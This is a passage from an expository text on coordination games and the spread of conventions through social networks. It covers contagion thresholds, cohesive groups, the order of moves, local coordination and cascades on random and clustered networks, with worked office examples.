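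The other property is uniformity. If the players are numbered in order of their distance, in steps, from some finite starting group, each player has some share of neighbours with lower numbers. The network is δ-uniform if, far enough out, no two players' shares differ by more than δ. Morris proved that a δ-uniform network with low neighbour growth has a contagion threshold of at least ½ − δ.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, far out, at most a share α of each player's neighbours are earlier, and that α is below one half. Each player then has at least (1 − α)/α links to later players for every link to an earlier one. A link between two players at the same distance adds one to both the total of later links and the total of earlier links, so the surplus of later links must come from links to players one step further out. The number of links between one distance and the next therefore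 grows by a factor of at least (1 − α)/α at every step. Since nobody has more than M neighbours, the number of players must grow exponentially too, which contradicts low neighbour growth. So α must be at least one half, and under δ-uniformity nobody far out has a share below α − δ.

The hierarchy shows that uniformity alone is not enough. Everyone below the top has m + 1 neighbours, and exactly one of them, the superior, comes earlier, so the network is perfectly uniform. But the number of players grows exponentially down the levels, and ξ is only 1/(m + 1).

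The square grid without diagonals shows that low growth alone is not enough either. The players at a given distance from the centre form a diamond. Those along its sides have two of their four neighbours closer to the centre, while the four at its corners have only one. When q is between one quarter and one half, a diamond-shaped seed therefore grows at the sides but not at the corners. The 13 players within two steps of the centre convert 12 more, completing a five-by-five square. Every player outside the square then has at most one neighbour in it, so the cascade stops. As players interact with others further away, this unevenness matters less, and ξ rises through 3/8, 5/12 and 7/16.

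A cascade that spreads fast at first tends to stall. Each player who switches has links back to players who have already switched and links onward to players who have not. The number of converts can grow quickly only if the onward links outnumber the links back, but then the converts are scattered among players with few links to each other, and the next players have few neighbours on action 1. A switch can replace each old mismatch with at most (1 − q)/q new ones, so at q = 0.45 the number of mismatched links can grow by at most 22 per cent per round. An action that is only slightly better than the old one can therefore spread only slowly, through players whose neighbours overlap.

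Morris discusses how fast real social networks grow, citing Stanley Milgram's 1967 experiment, which found a median distance of five steps between two randomly chosen people in the United States. Milgram estimated that each person had about 500 acquaintances. If no two people's acquaintances overlapped, a person would reach 125 million others in three steps, more than half the population. If instead all 200 million Americans stood in a circle and each knew the 250 people on either side, the median distance would be 200,000 steps, so the measured distance of five is far closer to the first case. Closer relationships overlap more, however. In a study of junior high school pupils by Anatol Rapoport and William Horvath, the network of best and second-best friends grew much more slowly than the network of seventh and eighth best friends.

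Contagion is possible even when the number of players within n steps grows exponentially. Morris takes a line on which each player interacts with the r nearest players on either side, and produces this growth by adding a hierarchy that gives each player up to m + 1 further neighbours anywhere on the line. If we number the players outwards from the middle of the line, everyone beyond a certain point has at least r earlier neighbours out of at most 2r + m + 1, so ξ is at least r/(2r + m + 1). When m is 2, this bound is 0.43 for r = 10 and 0.49 for r = 100. A few long-range links account for nearly all the growth, but most of each player's neighbours are still local and still determine what it does.

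Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, relate low neighbour growth to amenability, which roughly means that the network divides into communities with relatively few links between them. In their model, players have no prior preference between two actions and can exchange messages only over a limited distance before they choose. Players on amenable networks can keep the share of mismatched links close to zero by following local leaders, but no strategy can achieve this on other networks. However, having few links between communities can also hinder contagion from a seed. Morris's regions have low neighbour growth and few links between one region and the next, but their threshold is only 1/(m + 1), because the first player to switch in each new region must do so when only one neighbour plays action 1.

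### What the result depends on

Morris expects similar results for large finite populations, where the limit on the number of neighbours becomes important. In *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size*, Berger (2018) constructed finite networks of any size in which 18 deviators convert everybody, even though each player switches only when more than half of its neighbours play the other action. The deviators can switch back. One of these networks has 27,019 players, and the cascade takes 20 rounds however large the network is. To make a larger network, Berger copies most of the players many times and links the copies to the same small core, so some members of the core have more neighbours as the network grows. This doesn't contradict the limit of (M + 1) × K, because M grows too. Berger also proved that no finite seed can convert an infinite network under this rule.

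The contagion threshold also doesn't show how large a seed must be to succeed. In the circle of Americans who each know 500 people, q = 0.4 is well below the threshold of one half for the corresponding line. But nobody switches until 200 of their acquaintances have switched, so a seed of fewer than 200 people converts no one.

The proof that ξ is at most one half requires links to be mutual, because it counts each link once as an onward link and once as a link back. In an endless one-way chain, where each player cares only about matching the player before it, one forced deviator at the head converts everyone, even if q is 1. The proof also requires everyone to have the same q. If thresholds differ, players who need more than half of their neighbours to switch can still join an endless cascade, provided that others who need fewer switch first.

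*Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010) raises the practical objection that Morris's conditions concern local properties of a fixed infinite network, which someone has to check player by player. This is easy on a grid, where every player's position is alike, but much harder on a network with no regular pattern.

### Computing a cascade on a finite network

For a finite network and a given seed, an exact test based on cohesion determines whether the seed converts everyone. As Procaccia states it, the seed does so if and only if there is no group of players outside it in which every member has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. Higgins and Sabarwal (2021), in *Control and spread of contagion in networks*, point out that checking every group is infeasible. With 1,000 players and a seed of 100, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ groups to check, which would take about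 2.68 × 10²⁵⁴ years at one nanosecond each.

Their alternative is to run the cascade itself:

1. Put the seed on action 1 and everyone else on action 0.
2. Find every player on action 0 with at least a share q of its neighbours on action 1.
3. Switch all these players to action 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round in which nobody switches.

With 900 players outside the seed, the slowest possible cascade converts one player per round and needs about 405,000 checks, which an ordinary computer finishes almost instantly. In their main set of simulations, Higgins and Sabarwal ran their algorithms 1,782,000 times on networks of 1,000 players. The number of groups, which they say had held back applications for more than twenty years, was an obstacle only to using the cohesion test directly, because the procedure that replaces the test is essentially the best-response process that Morris started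 from, with switching back ruled out.

If the seed players have reason to stay on action 1, the final state is an equilibrium. Higgins and Sabarwal proved that it is the smallest equilibrium in which the whole seed plays action 1. They proved that enlarging the seed or lowering q never reduces the final number of players on action 1, and that a cascade that has stopped at one q can resume from the same point at a lower q. This gives a quick way to find the highest q at which a particular seed converts everyone.

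When A and B are the seed in the ring of eight with the extra link between C and G, only H switches at q = 0.4 before the cascade stops. Of the players still on the old format, C and G have the largest share of neighbours on the new one, at one third each. We can lower q to one third and continue from there without restarting. C and G then switch, followed by D and F, and then E. One third is therefore the highest q at which A and B can convert the whole network.

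The procedure assumes that no one goes back to action 0. If the seed players can go back, the result can depend on who moves first, as Neary shows with the six-player office network. Suppose the two employees who each have a further colleague start on the new format and everyone else starts on the old. If players who want to return to the old format move first, those two employees switch back, leaving everyone on the old one. If players who want to adopt the new format move first, the employee at the centre and the two further colleagues adopt it, then the last employee follows, leaving everyone on the new one.

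Langtry and colleagues use a similar procedure in reverse. They start with everyone on action 1, remove each player who would not stay there, and repeat until all the remaining players would stay. These players are the ones on action 1 in the largest equilibrium. The method works even if thresholds differ and links are one-way. When thresholds are positive, they divide the weight of each player's links by that player's threshold, so that everyone needs a total link weight of at least one to neighbours on action 1.

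## Where a cascade stops and how much mismatch remains

With the extra link between C and G in the ring of eight, A and B could convert only H at q = 0.4. C, D, E, F and G kept the old format because they work mostly with each other. D, E and F have no colleagues outside this group, and C and G each have only one outside colleague out of three. A third is below the 0.4 needed to switch.

### Groups that never switch

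Morris measures this property by a group's cohesion, the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. A group is p-cohesive if its cohesion is at least p. The five players above form a 2/3-cohesive group. Without the link between C and G, the same five would be only 1/2-cohesive, because C and G would each have one neighbour inside and one outside.

A group that starts on action 0 never switches if its cohesion is above 1 − q. The first member to switch would still have all its neighbours in the group on 0, and they make up more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours. Fewer than a share q could then be on action 1, so switching would not be a best response. This holds whatever outsiders do and whatever order players move in, and the same reasoning applies to each member if several try to switch at once. If the cohesion is exactly 1 − q, a member whose outside neighbours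 have all switched may be indifferent, and under Morris's rule for ties it then switches too.

A group's cohesion depends on the member with the smallest share of neighbours in the group, so even a very large group can have low cohesion. Morris considers the group of players 1 to N on an endless line. Nearly all of them have both neighbours in the group, but players 1 and N have only one each, so the cohesion is one half however large N is. When q is below one half, the new format spreads inwards from the ends. On the square grid without diagonals, all the players on or above a given row form a 3/4-cohesive group, since players in that row have three neighbours in the group and one below it.

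Only infinite groups are that cohesive on this grid. In any finite group, the rightmost member of the highest row has outsiders above it and to its right, so the group is at most 1/2-cohesive. A rectangular block of players using the old format, surrounded by players using the new one, therefore switches to the new format, starting at its corners, whenever q is below one half.

Only cohesive groups can stop a cascade. Suppose nobody can switch back and a cascade ends before reaching everyone. Each player still on action 0 must have fewer than a share q of its neighbours on action 1, or it would switch, so more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours are also still on 0. The players left behind therefore form a blocking group. It is the largest one outside the seed, because no member of any other blocking group outside the seed could have switched either.

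On an infinite network, a few small blocking groups do not prevent contagion, because a larger finite seed can include them. Morris proved that the contagion threshold ξ is the smallest p for which an infinite (1 − p)-cohesive group remains no matter which finite set of players we remove. On the grid without diagonals, ξ is one quarter. Any finite set we remove lies below some row, and the players above that row form an infinite 3/4-cohesive group.

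### Two conventions side by side

Both actions can last only if the players on 1 form a q-cohesive group and the players on 0 form a (1 − q)-cohesive one. Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, show that a group can keep action 1 while everyone else plays 0 if each member has at least a share q of its neighbours in the group and each outsider has less than that. As q rises, the first requirement becomes harder to meet and the second easier, so each group has its own range of q in which it can keep action 1. In the ring with the extra link, A, B and H form a 1/2-cohesive group, and no outsider has more than a third of its neighbours in it. They can therefore keep the new format to themselves when q is above 1/3 and no higher than 1/2.

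Suppose an office has two teams of four. Within each team, everyone works with everyone else, which makes six links per team. The only link between the teams joins Lena in the first to Omar in the second, so there are 13 links in all. Everyone starts on the old format, and then the whole first team moves to the new one.

| Threshold | What happens | Mismatched links |
|---|---|---|
| q at most 1/4 | The second team follows | 0 of 13 |
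| q above 1/4 and at most 3/4 | Each team keeps its own format | 1 of 13 |
| q above 3/4 | The first team goes back | 0 of 13 |

Omar has four colleagues, and only Lena has moved to the new format, so he moves if q is at most 1/4. Each of his teammates then has one of three colleagues on the new format, which is enough for the whole team to follow. If q is above 1/4, Omar stays put, and his teammates have no reason to move before he does. Lena has three of her four colleagues on the new format, so she stays on it unless q is above 3/4. If she goes back, each of her teammates has only two of three colleagues still on the new format, and they go back as well.

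With the usual payoffs, q is 0.4 and the split lasts. The total payoff is 60, compared with 52 before the change and 78 if everyone used the new format. Of the 18 lost, 6 comes from the mismatched link and 12 from the second team matching on the worse format. Counting mismatches can therefore greatly understate the loss when a cascade stops halfway.

Jackson and Storms use such splits to define communities. Two people belong to the same community if they act alike in every equilibrium at a given threshold. At q = 0.4, this office's communities are exactly its two teams. In friendship data from an American high school, Jackson and Storms found that a threshold based on the share of friends who smoke explained smoking better than one based on the number who do. This supports the kind of threshold that coordination games imply, though pupils who smoke may also seek out friends who smoke, which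 would produce similar clusters without any influence between friends.

### When a split is possible

Morris shows that two conventions can co-exist in equilibrium for every q from ξ to 1 − ξ if the network has low neighbour growth. This range runs from 1/4 to 3/4 on the square grid without diagonals, and is the single value q = 1/2 on the line. At q = 0.4 on the grid, for example, four players in a two-by-two square can keep the new format while everyone else uses the old one, because each has two of its four neighbours in the square and no outsider has more than one. The eight links between the square and the other players stay mismatched.

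The proof starts from the fact that two separate groups, one q-cohesive and the other (1 − q)-cohesive, are enough for an equilibrium in which both actions are played. The first group plays action 1, the second plays action 0, and everyone else starts at 0 and switches to 1 whenever that is a best response. Members of the second group keep playing 0 because enough of their neighbours are also in the group. When no more players want to switch, the result is an equilibrium.

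We still need to find the two groups. For q between ξ and one half, Morris's result on blocking groups gives a (1 − q)-cohesive group, even after we set aside any finite set of players for the other group. Low neighbour growth gives a finite 1/2-cohesive group, which is also q-cohesive. To find it, we take all the players within n steps of some starting point. If the network grows slowly, then for some n the outermost layer is a tiny fraction of these players. We then let a rival action spread inwards from that layer among players who switch only if slightly more than half of their neighbours do. By the link count in the previous section, K deviators can bring the total number playing the rival action to at most (M + 1) × K, where M is the maximum number of neighbours. If the layer is small enough, some players inside never switch, and each of them has at least half of its neighbours among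 the others who never switch. For q above one half, the same argument works with the two actions exchanged.

Conventions can also co-exist outside this range. Suppose a team of four players are all linked to each other, and one of them is also linked to a player on an endless line. The contagion threshold of the whole network is still one half, because a finite seed can include the team. But if the team starts on the old format and everyone else starts on the new one, only a quarter of the linked member's neighbours use the new format, so at q = 0.4 the team never switches. A high contagion threshold guarantees that some seed converts everybody, but many other seeds may leave some players on the old format.

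With only two actions, the border between conventions must be sharp. *Nonlinear Nonlocal Diffusion Equations for the Analysis of Coordination* (McAlister, Fefferman and Mengesha, 2025) studies a continuous model in which actions vary by degree, as accents do, and players whose actions are close enough still understand each other. In this model, gradual transitions collapse over time into separate blocks, and the players within each block share the same action. The paper concludes that coordination alone cannot explain the gradual shifts in dialect seen across some regions.

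### How the order of moves can decide the outcome

In the previous section, the six-player office network ended up entirely on one format or the other, depending on who moved first. A split is also possible, and Neary shows how to find the limits of the possible outcomes. Cleo, the employee at the centre, works with Lou, Ned and Pat. Ned also works with Nina, and Pat with Pia. Nina and Lou start on the new format and the other four on the old one, with q = 0.4.

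Three people want to change. Nina and Lou would each go back to the old format, because each has only one colleague, and that colleague uses it. Ned would adopt the new one, because Nina, one of his two colleagues, uses it.

If Nina and Lou go back to the old format first, the new format disappears. If everyone who wants the new format adopts it before anyone goes back, Ned, Cleo, Pat and Pia switch in turn and it takes over. The network splits if Lou goes back and Ned then adopts the new format before Nina leaves it. Ned and Nina then keep it for good, but Cleo stays on the old format because only one in three of her colleagues uses the new one, and her link with Ned remains mismatched.

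Neary generalises the first two of these paths. The process he calls contagion up allows only switches in one direction, and contagion down allows only switches in the other. Each runs until nobody wants to switch in its direction, and the order of moves doesn't affect where it ends. Running one after the other always leads to an equilibrium. For example, once nobody wants to go back to the old format, further adoptions of the new one only make going back less attractive, so still nobody wants to go back when the second process ends.

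Neary proved that these two runs give the extremes of what players can reach by making best responses one at a time. The final number of players on the new format is smallest if all returns to the old format come first, and largest if all adoptions come first. Two short calculations therefore bound the effect of timing. If both runs end in the same equilibrium, timing does not affect the outcome.

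Not every equilibrium between the extremes is reachable, however. The six-player network has another split, in which only Pat and Pia use the new format, but play cannot reach it from Neary's starting point. Pat would first need a colleague on the new format. Pia would not adopt it before him, so that colleague would have to be Cleo, who adopts it only if Lou and Ned both use it. Once Cleo, Lou and Ned all use the new format, at least half of each one's colleagues are in that group of three, so none of them ever switches back.

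The range of possible outcomes can only narrow as play goes on. Neary measures its width by counting the players whose actions differ between the two extremes. In this example the count starts at six, and the first move already rules out many outcomes.

| First to move | Outcomes still possible | Players whose final action is open |
|---|---|---|
| Nina goes back | Everyone on the old format | 0 |
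| Lou goes back | Everyone on the old format, or Ned and Nina alone on the new | 2 |
| Ned adopts the new format | Everyone on the new format, or Ned and Nina alone on it | 4 |

This narrowing holds even when players move simultaneously, but it need not lead to a single outcome. In the ring of eight where A, C, E and G alternate with B, D, F and H, the extremes remain everyone on the old format and everyone on the new one as long as the alternation lasts.

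### Mismatch that local communication cannot remove

The mismatches described so far are those that remain after a cascade. In Hutchcroft and colleagues' model of local communication, players first exchange messages with anyone within r steps, then all choose an action once, simultaneously. The model has no seed and no chain of best responses, and it gives the least mismatch that players could achieve.

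In this pure coordination game, a player gets 0 for each match and −2 for each mismatch. The two actions are interchangeable beforehand, so each player is equally likely to end up with either one. This rules out the easy solution in which everybody already knows to play action 0. Inefficiency is the average loss per link, which equals twice the share of mismatched links. It is 0 if everyone matches and averages 1 if everyone chooses by tossing a coin.

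On a long line, players can do well by following local leaders. Divide the line into communities of 2r + 1 neighbouring players and let the middle one lead. The leader tosses a coin and privately tells everyone in the community the result, which they all play. Mismatches occur only at the borders between communities. One link in 2r + 1 crosses a border, and its two ends differ half the time, so the inefficiency is

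2 × ½ × 1/(2r + 1) = 1/(2r + 1)

With r = 10, this is 1/21, so on average one link in 42 is mismatched.

Hutchcroft and colleagues proved that no scheme does better than the leader scheme on a ring that is long compared with r. Two players who are 2r + 1 steps apart cannot have heard from anyone in common, so their actions are independent and differ half the time. When they differ, at least one of the 2r + 1 links between them must be mismatched. The chances of a mismatch on those links therefore add up to at least one half, which is the total under the leader scheme.

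The same idea extends to other amenable networks. A network is (ε, r)-amenable if we can split it into connected parts, each with a member within r steps of all the others, so that at most a fraction ε of all links run between parts. On the square grid, blocks of r + 1 by r + 1 players give an ε of about 1/(r + 1).

1. If a network is (ε, r)-amenable, there is an equilibrium in which players follow local leaders and the expected inefficiency is at most ε.
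2. If players can achieve an expected inefficiency of ε by any method at all, the network is (√(8ε), r)-amenable.

In the first theorem, nobody gains by disobeying their leader. A player knows what its own community will do but not how the coin landed in neighbouring communities, so it matches each outside neighbour half the time whatever it does. This requires the messages to be private. If leaders announce their choices publicly, a player with more neighbours in the next community than in its own would rather follow that community's leader. Hutchcroft and colleagues deal with this by expelling such players one at a time until each remaining community is 1/2-cohesive in Morris's sense. Each expulsion removes at least one border link, so the process soon ends. The guarantee weakens from ε to ε times the maximum number of neighbours any player has.

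The second theorem applies even if players are willing to act against their own interests. Its proof shows how to use any successful method to divide the network into communities. It starts from how much each person within r steps of a player influences that player's action. Neighbours who nearly always match must have similar patterns of influence. Each player then gets a leader, drawn at random with probability proportional to influence on that player. The draws use shared randomness, so players with similar patterns usually get the same leader. Players with the same leader form a community, and few links run between communities.

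The theorem also implies a minimum amount of mismatch. If every division into parts of radius r cuts at least a share δ of the links, inefficiency is at least δ²/8. This bound is weak, since even when every such division cuts at least half the links, it guarantees an inefficiency of only 1/32. On most networks, it is not known whether players could ever do better than by following local leaders.

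In an endless tree, a community can have more links leading out of it than members. If each player has two subordinates, the first ten levels contain 1,023 players, 512 of them in the bottom row, and 1,024 links lead out. Adding more levels doesn't help, because the bottom row always contains more than half of the members. A finite hierarchy can be divided into groups with few links between them, because its lowest players have no subordinates. If each group spans five levels, it has 31 players and one link upwards, so only about one link in 31 runs between groups.

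Sparse random networks resemble the endless tree. In a very large one where everybody has three neighbours, short loops are rare, so almost every compact part is a tree. A tree with k players has k − 1 links inside it. Its members have 3k link ends in total, and the inside links use 2(k − 1) of them, which leaves k + 2 links going out. Each cut link joins two parts, so the number of cut links is half the sum of these outgoing links over all the parts. Any such division therefore cuts at least about a third of all links. Following local leaders then leaves at least about one link in six mismatched, and raising r does not help unless r grows with the network. Hutchcroft and colleagues show that the same problem affects random networks in which each pair of players is linked independently with the same probability, provided the average number of neighbours is above one.

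These results also limit what repeated play can achieve in a short time. After t rounds, a player's action can depend only on what happened within t steps of that player. So on networks that are hard to divide, players who start without a common convention cannot match their neighbours almost everywhere after a fixed number of rounds, whatever rule they use to revise their actions.

### Insular groups protect good and bad conventions alike

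Whether a blocking group is useful depends on which convention it blocks. Suppose the two teams of four play the investment game, in which mutual investment pays each player 1, a lone investor loses 2 and staying out pays 0. If everyone invests, the total payoff is 26. If the first team then stops investing, Omar still earns 3 from his teammates and loses 2 on his link with Lena, so he and his team keep investing. The total falls to 10, but it would have fallen to 0 if the second team had stopped too.

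In the second case, nobody invests at first, and then the first team starts. Lena keeps investing by the same arithmetic, but Omar would lose 2 on each of three links and gain only 1 on the fourth, so the second team stays out. The total is again 10, but it would have been 26 if the second team had joined. Having only one link between the teams raised the total by 10 in the first case and lowered it by 16 in the second.

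Whether adding links between the teams ends the split depends on where the links go. In the file-format example with q = 0.4, suppose four links join the teams, pairing each member of one with a member of the other. Every player still has three quarters of its colleagues in its own team, so both formats survive, and 4 of the 16 links are mismatched, four times as many as before. Now suppose the four links instead run from just two members of the second team, each of whom works with two people in the first. Each of these two earns 6 with either format. If one of them switches to the new format, the other strictly prefers to follow, and then so do their two teammates, which leaves no mismatched links.

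Insularity also makes it easier for a cascade to start. *Optimal targeting in super-modular games* (Como, Durand and Fagnani, 2020) suggests measuring an equilibrium's resilience by the smallest number of forced deviators who can overturn it. At q = 0.4, this number is three both for the two teams with one link between them and for an office where all eight people work with each other. Two forced deviators in the fully linked office convert nobody, since each of the others has only two of seven colleagues on the new format, but two in the same insular team convert the rest of that team. Three deviators convert the whole fully linked office, while three in one insular team leave the other team unconverted. A single measure of resilience therefore doesn't show that the insular office is worse at preventing a cascade but better at containing one.

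In the simulations in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2010), clusters in social networks protected conventions with lower payoffs and left the network polarised. But when players also occasionally switched at random, a minority convention with even a tiny payoff advantage could take over the whole network, partly because of the same clusters.

The example of the two teams suggests why. At q = 0.4, the first team can keep the new format when nobody else uses it. If one of Omar's teammates then tries it by mistake, half of Omar's colleagues are on the new format, and he will adopt it if he reconsiders his choice before she corrects her mistake. The rest of his team will follow. The first team would return to the old format only if two of Lena's teammates made a mistake at the same time.

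## Random networks, unequal players and the choice of seed

We can check a team of four player by player, but for a large, irregular network we may know little more than how many neighbours players have. Researchers then often study a random network that matches those numbers. They build it by giving each player as many link ends as it has neighbours, then pairing the ends at random. Short loops are rare in large, sparse networks of this kind, so two neighbours of the same player are almost never linked to each other.

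### Players who follow a single neighbour

Suppose one forced deviator moves to action 1 in such a network, so that each of its neighbours has exactly one neighbour on action 1. A player with k neighbours then switches only if 1/k exceeds q, that is, if it has fewer than 1/q neighbours. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, calls these players vulnerable. At q = 0.18, 1/q is about 5.6, so players with up to five neighbours are vulnerable, and a player with six needs a second neighbour on action 1 before it switches.

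When a vulnerable player switches, its other neighbours each gain one neighbour on action 1, and the vulnerable ones among them switch too. Early on, the cascade can therefore spread only through vulnerable players. If they form small clusters, cut off from each other by players with more neighbours, the cascade ends in the cluster where it began. If one connected cluster contains a fixed share of the network, however large the network is, a single deviator in or next to that cluster converts all of it.

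### The cascade condition

Let D be the number of neighbours of a randomly chosen player, p_k the share of players with k neighbours, and E an average over all players. A player with many neighbours is at the end of many links, so a randomly chosen link leads to a player with k neighbours with probability k·p_k/E[D]. If k is below 1/q, that player switches and has k − 1 other links along which the cascade can continue. Otherwise this branch of the cascade ends. The average number of onward links for each link followed is therefore

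E[D(D − 1); D < 1/q] / E[D]

where the condition after the semicolon means that players with 1/q or more neighbours count as zero. When this ratio is below one, the cascade dies out. When it is above one, the cascade can keep growing, so a large cascade requires

E[D(D − 1); D < 1/q] > E[D]

Watts derived this condition and conjectured that large cascades are possible only when the vulnerable players form a connected mass. Marc Lelarge proved it in *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*. If the condition holds, a randomly chosen forced deviator has a positive chance of converting a fixed share of the network. If the inequality is reversed, even many randomly chosen deviators convert only a negligible share, as long as they are themselves a negligible share of the population.

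So no single deviator can start a large cascade in any of these random networks when q is above one third. Only players with one or two neighbours would follow it. A player with two neighbours has just one link left to pass the change along, so the cascade never branches and ends at the first player with three or more neighbours. This limit is stricter than Morris's general limit of one half. The office's new format has a q of 0.4, so it meets Morris's limit but not this one. If everyone has the same number of neighbours r, and r is at least three, the limit is 1/r, as in an endless hierarchy.

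### Too few links and too many

In the simplest random network, every pair of players has the same small chance of being linked. The number of neighbours then follows a Poisson distribution, p_k = e^(−z)·z^k/k!, where z is the mean degree. Since k(k − 1)·p_k equals z²·p_(k−2), the ratio at q = 0.18 simplifies to z times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is at most 3.

| Mean degree | Vulnerable players | Onward links per link followed | Chance that one forced deviator starts a large cascade |
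|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 | 87% |
| 4 | 79% | 1.73 | 87% |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 | 70% |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 | 0 |

Raising the mean degree from 5 to 6 ends the risk from a single deviator. At 6, almost half of the players would still follow a single deviating neighbour, but most of their links lead to players who would not.

Large cascades are possible only for mean degrees between about 1.02 and 5.76. Below a mean degree of 1, the network consists of small separate pieces, and a cascade cannot leave the piece where it starts. Just above 1, the network has a large connected part, but Lelarge describes the path of a cascade through it as almost a line. One player with six or more neighbours is enough to block that path.

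A higher q narrows this range, and in Poisson networks it vanishes once q reaches one quarter. Only players with three or fewer neighbours would then be certain to follow one deviator, and the ratio does not exceed 0.84 at any mean degree. In the office example, the payoff from matching on the new format would have to be above 6, instead of 3, for a single deviator to have any chance. In the networks Lelarge examines where a few players have very many neighbours, q must be below one ninth, which requires a payoff above 16.

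### Small shocks with very different effects

The last column of the table depends on where the deviator is. A deviator starts a large cascade if it is in the connected mass of vulnerable players or next to it. Watts found that the combined size of this mass and its neighbours closely matched how often large cascades occurred in simulations with 10,000 players.

Near the upper limit, the connected mass is small. At a mean degree of 5.75, only about 3 per cent of forced deviators start a large cascade, and the others convert at most a few players around them. But when a large cascade starts, it reaches almost everyone. Once the vulnerable players in the mass have switched, many players with six or more neighbours have at least two neighbours on action 1. At q = 0.18, two are enough to convert anyone with up to 11 neighbours, and those switches help convert players with even more.

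A network like this can absorb dozens of single deviations and then change completely after one more of the same size. Watts describes such systems as robust yet fragile. In one set of his simulations at the upper limit, with 1,000 players and a mean degree of 6.14, one in 1,000 deviations started a large cascade, which took over the entire network. (The limit is less exact in finite networks.) A long run of harmless deviations is therefore weak evidence that the network is safe. Near the lower limit, cascades come in all sizes, with larger ones steadily rarer, so there is more warning of a large one.

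Watts's simulations also suggested that a successful cascade always reaches the whole connected part of the network. Lelarge showed that this is not true in Poisson networks near the lower limit, where both actions can survive in large connected groups.

These results assume that the deviator is forced to keep deviating. If deviators can switch back, two vulnerable neighbours in the connected mass, like A and B on the ring, are enough. Lelarge calculates that, for most mean degrees between the two limits, someone picking pairs of neighbours at random would need fewer than two attempts on average to find such a pair.

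### Many deviators at once

Adding links protects the network against one deviator more than it protects against many. Kobayashi and Onaga (2022), in *Dynamics of diffusion on monoplex and multiplex networks*, use an equation that covers both cases. Let s be the share of players who are randomly chosen forced deviators, and let x be the chance that a player's neighbour has switched before the player itself does. Then

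x = s + (1 − s) × (chance that enough of the neighbour's other neighbours have switched)

The word "other" matters because the player has not switched yet and so cannot have influenced its neighbour. Kobayashi and Onaga show that simpler methods that ignore this tend to overestimate how often large cascades happen and how far they go. We find the outcome by starting with x = s, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the new x, and repeating until x settles.

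At q = 0.18 and a mean degree of 6, x stays small if fewer than about one player in 6,000 is a forced deviator. Above that share, x rises until almost everyone has switched. In a network of a million people, about 170 randomly placed deviators can therefore cause almost everyone to switch, although no single deviator can. At a mean degree of 8, the share needed is about one player in 160.

Lelarge attributes the jump to small cascades combining. When deviators are rare, each starts its own small cascade, which stops at players with many neighbours. When there are enough deviators, several small cascades reach the same well-connected player and together convert it. Extra links raise the number of deviators needed, but they also make the cascade larger once it starts.

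### Clustering

In real social networks, people's friends often know each other, a feature that random networks leave out. Coupechoux and Lelarge (2018), in *How Clustering Affects Epidemics in Random Networks*, add it by replacing some players with groups. A player with r neighbours becomes r players, all linked to each other, and each takes over one of the original links. Every member then has r neighbours, r − 1 inside the group and one outside.

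Such a group switches completely or not at all. If r is below 1/q, the first member to see an outside neighbour switch follows it, and the rest follow that member. If r is above 1/q, the group is so cohesive that no member ever switches, even when every outside neighbour has.

For a fair comparison, the clustered network must have the same distribution of neighbours as the unclustered one. If every player belongs to such a group, each has exactly one link out of it, so an outside link is equally likely to lead to any player. The condition for a large cascade becomes

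E[D − 1; D < 1/q] > 1

Two invented networks, both with q = 0.18, show how clustering can either help or hinder a cascade.

| Neighbours | Onward links, no clustering | Onward links, full clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of players have 1, one third have 3 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Half of players have 4, half have 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Clustering makes well-connected players harder to reach from outside, because most of their links go to each other. In the sparse network, the players with three neighbours spread the change. Without clustering, three in five links lead to them, but with full clustering only one in three outside links does. In the dense network, the players with 20 neighbours block the change. Clustering reduces the share of links that lead to them from five in six to one in two.

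Coupechoux and Lelarge find the same pattern in networks where a few players have many neighbours. Clustering lowers the highest q at which one deviator can start a large cascade when the mean degree is 1.65, and raises it when the mean degree is about 46. When the mean degree is 3.22, a little clustering raises this limit, but a lot of clustering lowers it.

Clustering makes cascades smaller even where it makes large ones possible. In an unclustered network, a player with 20 neighbours can eventually switch after four of them do, but in a fully clustered network, groups of such players never switch. This result depends on each member having only one link outside the group. Real groups overlap more, so a cascade could enter them from several directions.

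### Players with different thresholds

Players may also differ in their thresholds, the fraction of neighbours that must switch before they do. In the random network, we can allow for this by counting a player with k neighbours as vulnerable if its own threshold is at most 1/k.

Suppose everyone has six neighbours and a threshold of 0.18. Nobody follows a single deviator, since one sixth is about 0.17. If half the players instead have a threshold of 0.12 and the other half 0.24, the average threshold is unchanged, but half the players will follow one neighbour. Each of these players has five onward links, so each link followed leads to an average of 2.5 onward links, well above one.

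Watts found that more varied thresholds generally make large cascades possible in more networks, while more varied numbers of neighbours make them less likely to start from a random deviator. The effects differ because a player who is vulnerable due to a low threshold may also have many neighbours to influence, while one who is vulnerable due to having few neighbours can influence only those few.

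*Random utility coordination games on networks* (Pęski, 2025) studies the opposite extreme from a sparse network, where each player has so many neighbours that no single one matters much. Thresholds are drawn independently from the same distribution. Let P(x) be the share of players whose threshold is at most x. In what Pęski calls a fuzzy convention x, almost every player with a threshold below x plays action 1, and almost every player with a higher threshold plays action 0. A share of about P(x) of each player's neighbours then plays action 1, so the convention can be an equilibrium only if P(x) = x.

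More than one x may satisfy this equation. In Pęski's numerical example, 30 per cent of players always choose action 1, another 30 per cent always choose action 0, and the remaining 40 per cent choose action 1 if at least 55 per cent of their neighbours do. If everyone interacts with everyone else, two outcomes are stable. The middle group can choose action 0, since only 30 per cent of players then choose action 1, or it can choose action 1, since 70 per cent then do.

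To choose between them, Pęski finds the x that maximises

∫₀ˣ (y − P⁻¹(y)) dy

We can read this integral as a running total of gains and losses as players switch to action 1 in order, from the lowest threshold to the highest. When a share y has switched, the next player's threshold is P⁻¹(y), so y − P⁻¹(y) measures how much that player would gain or lose by switching. The best x, which Pęski writes as x*, is where the total is highest.

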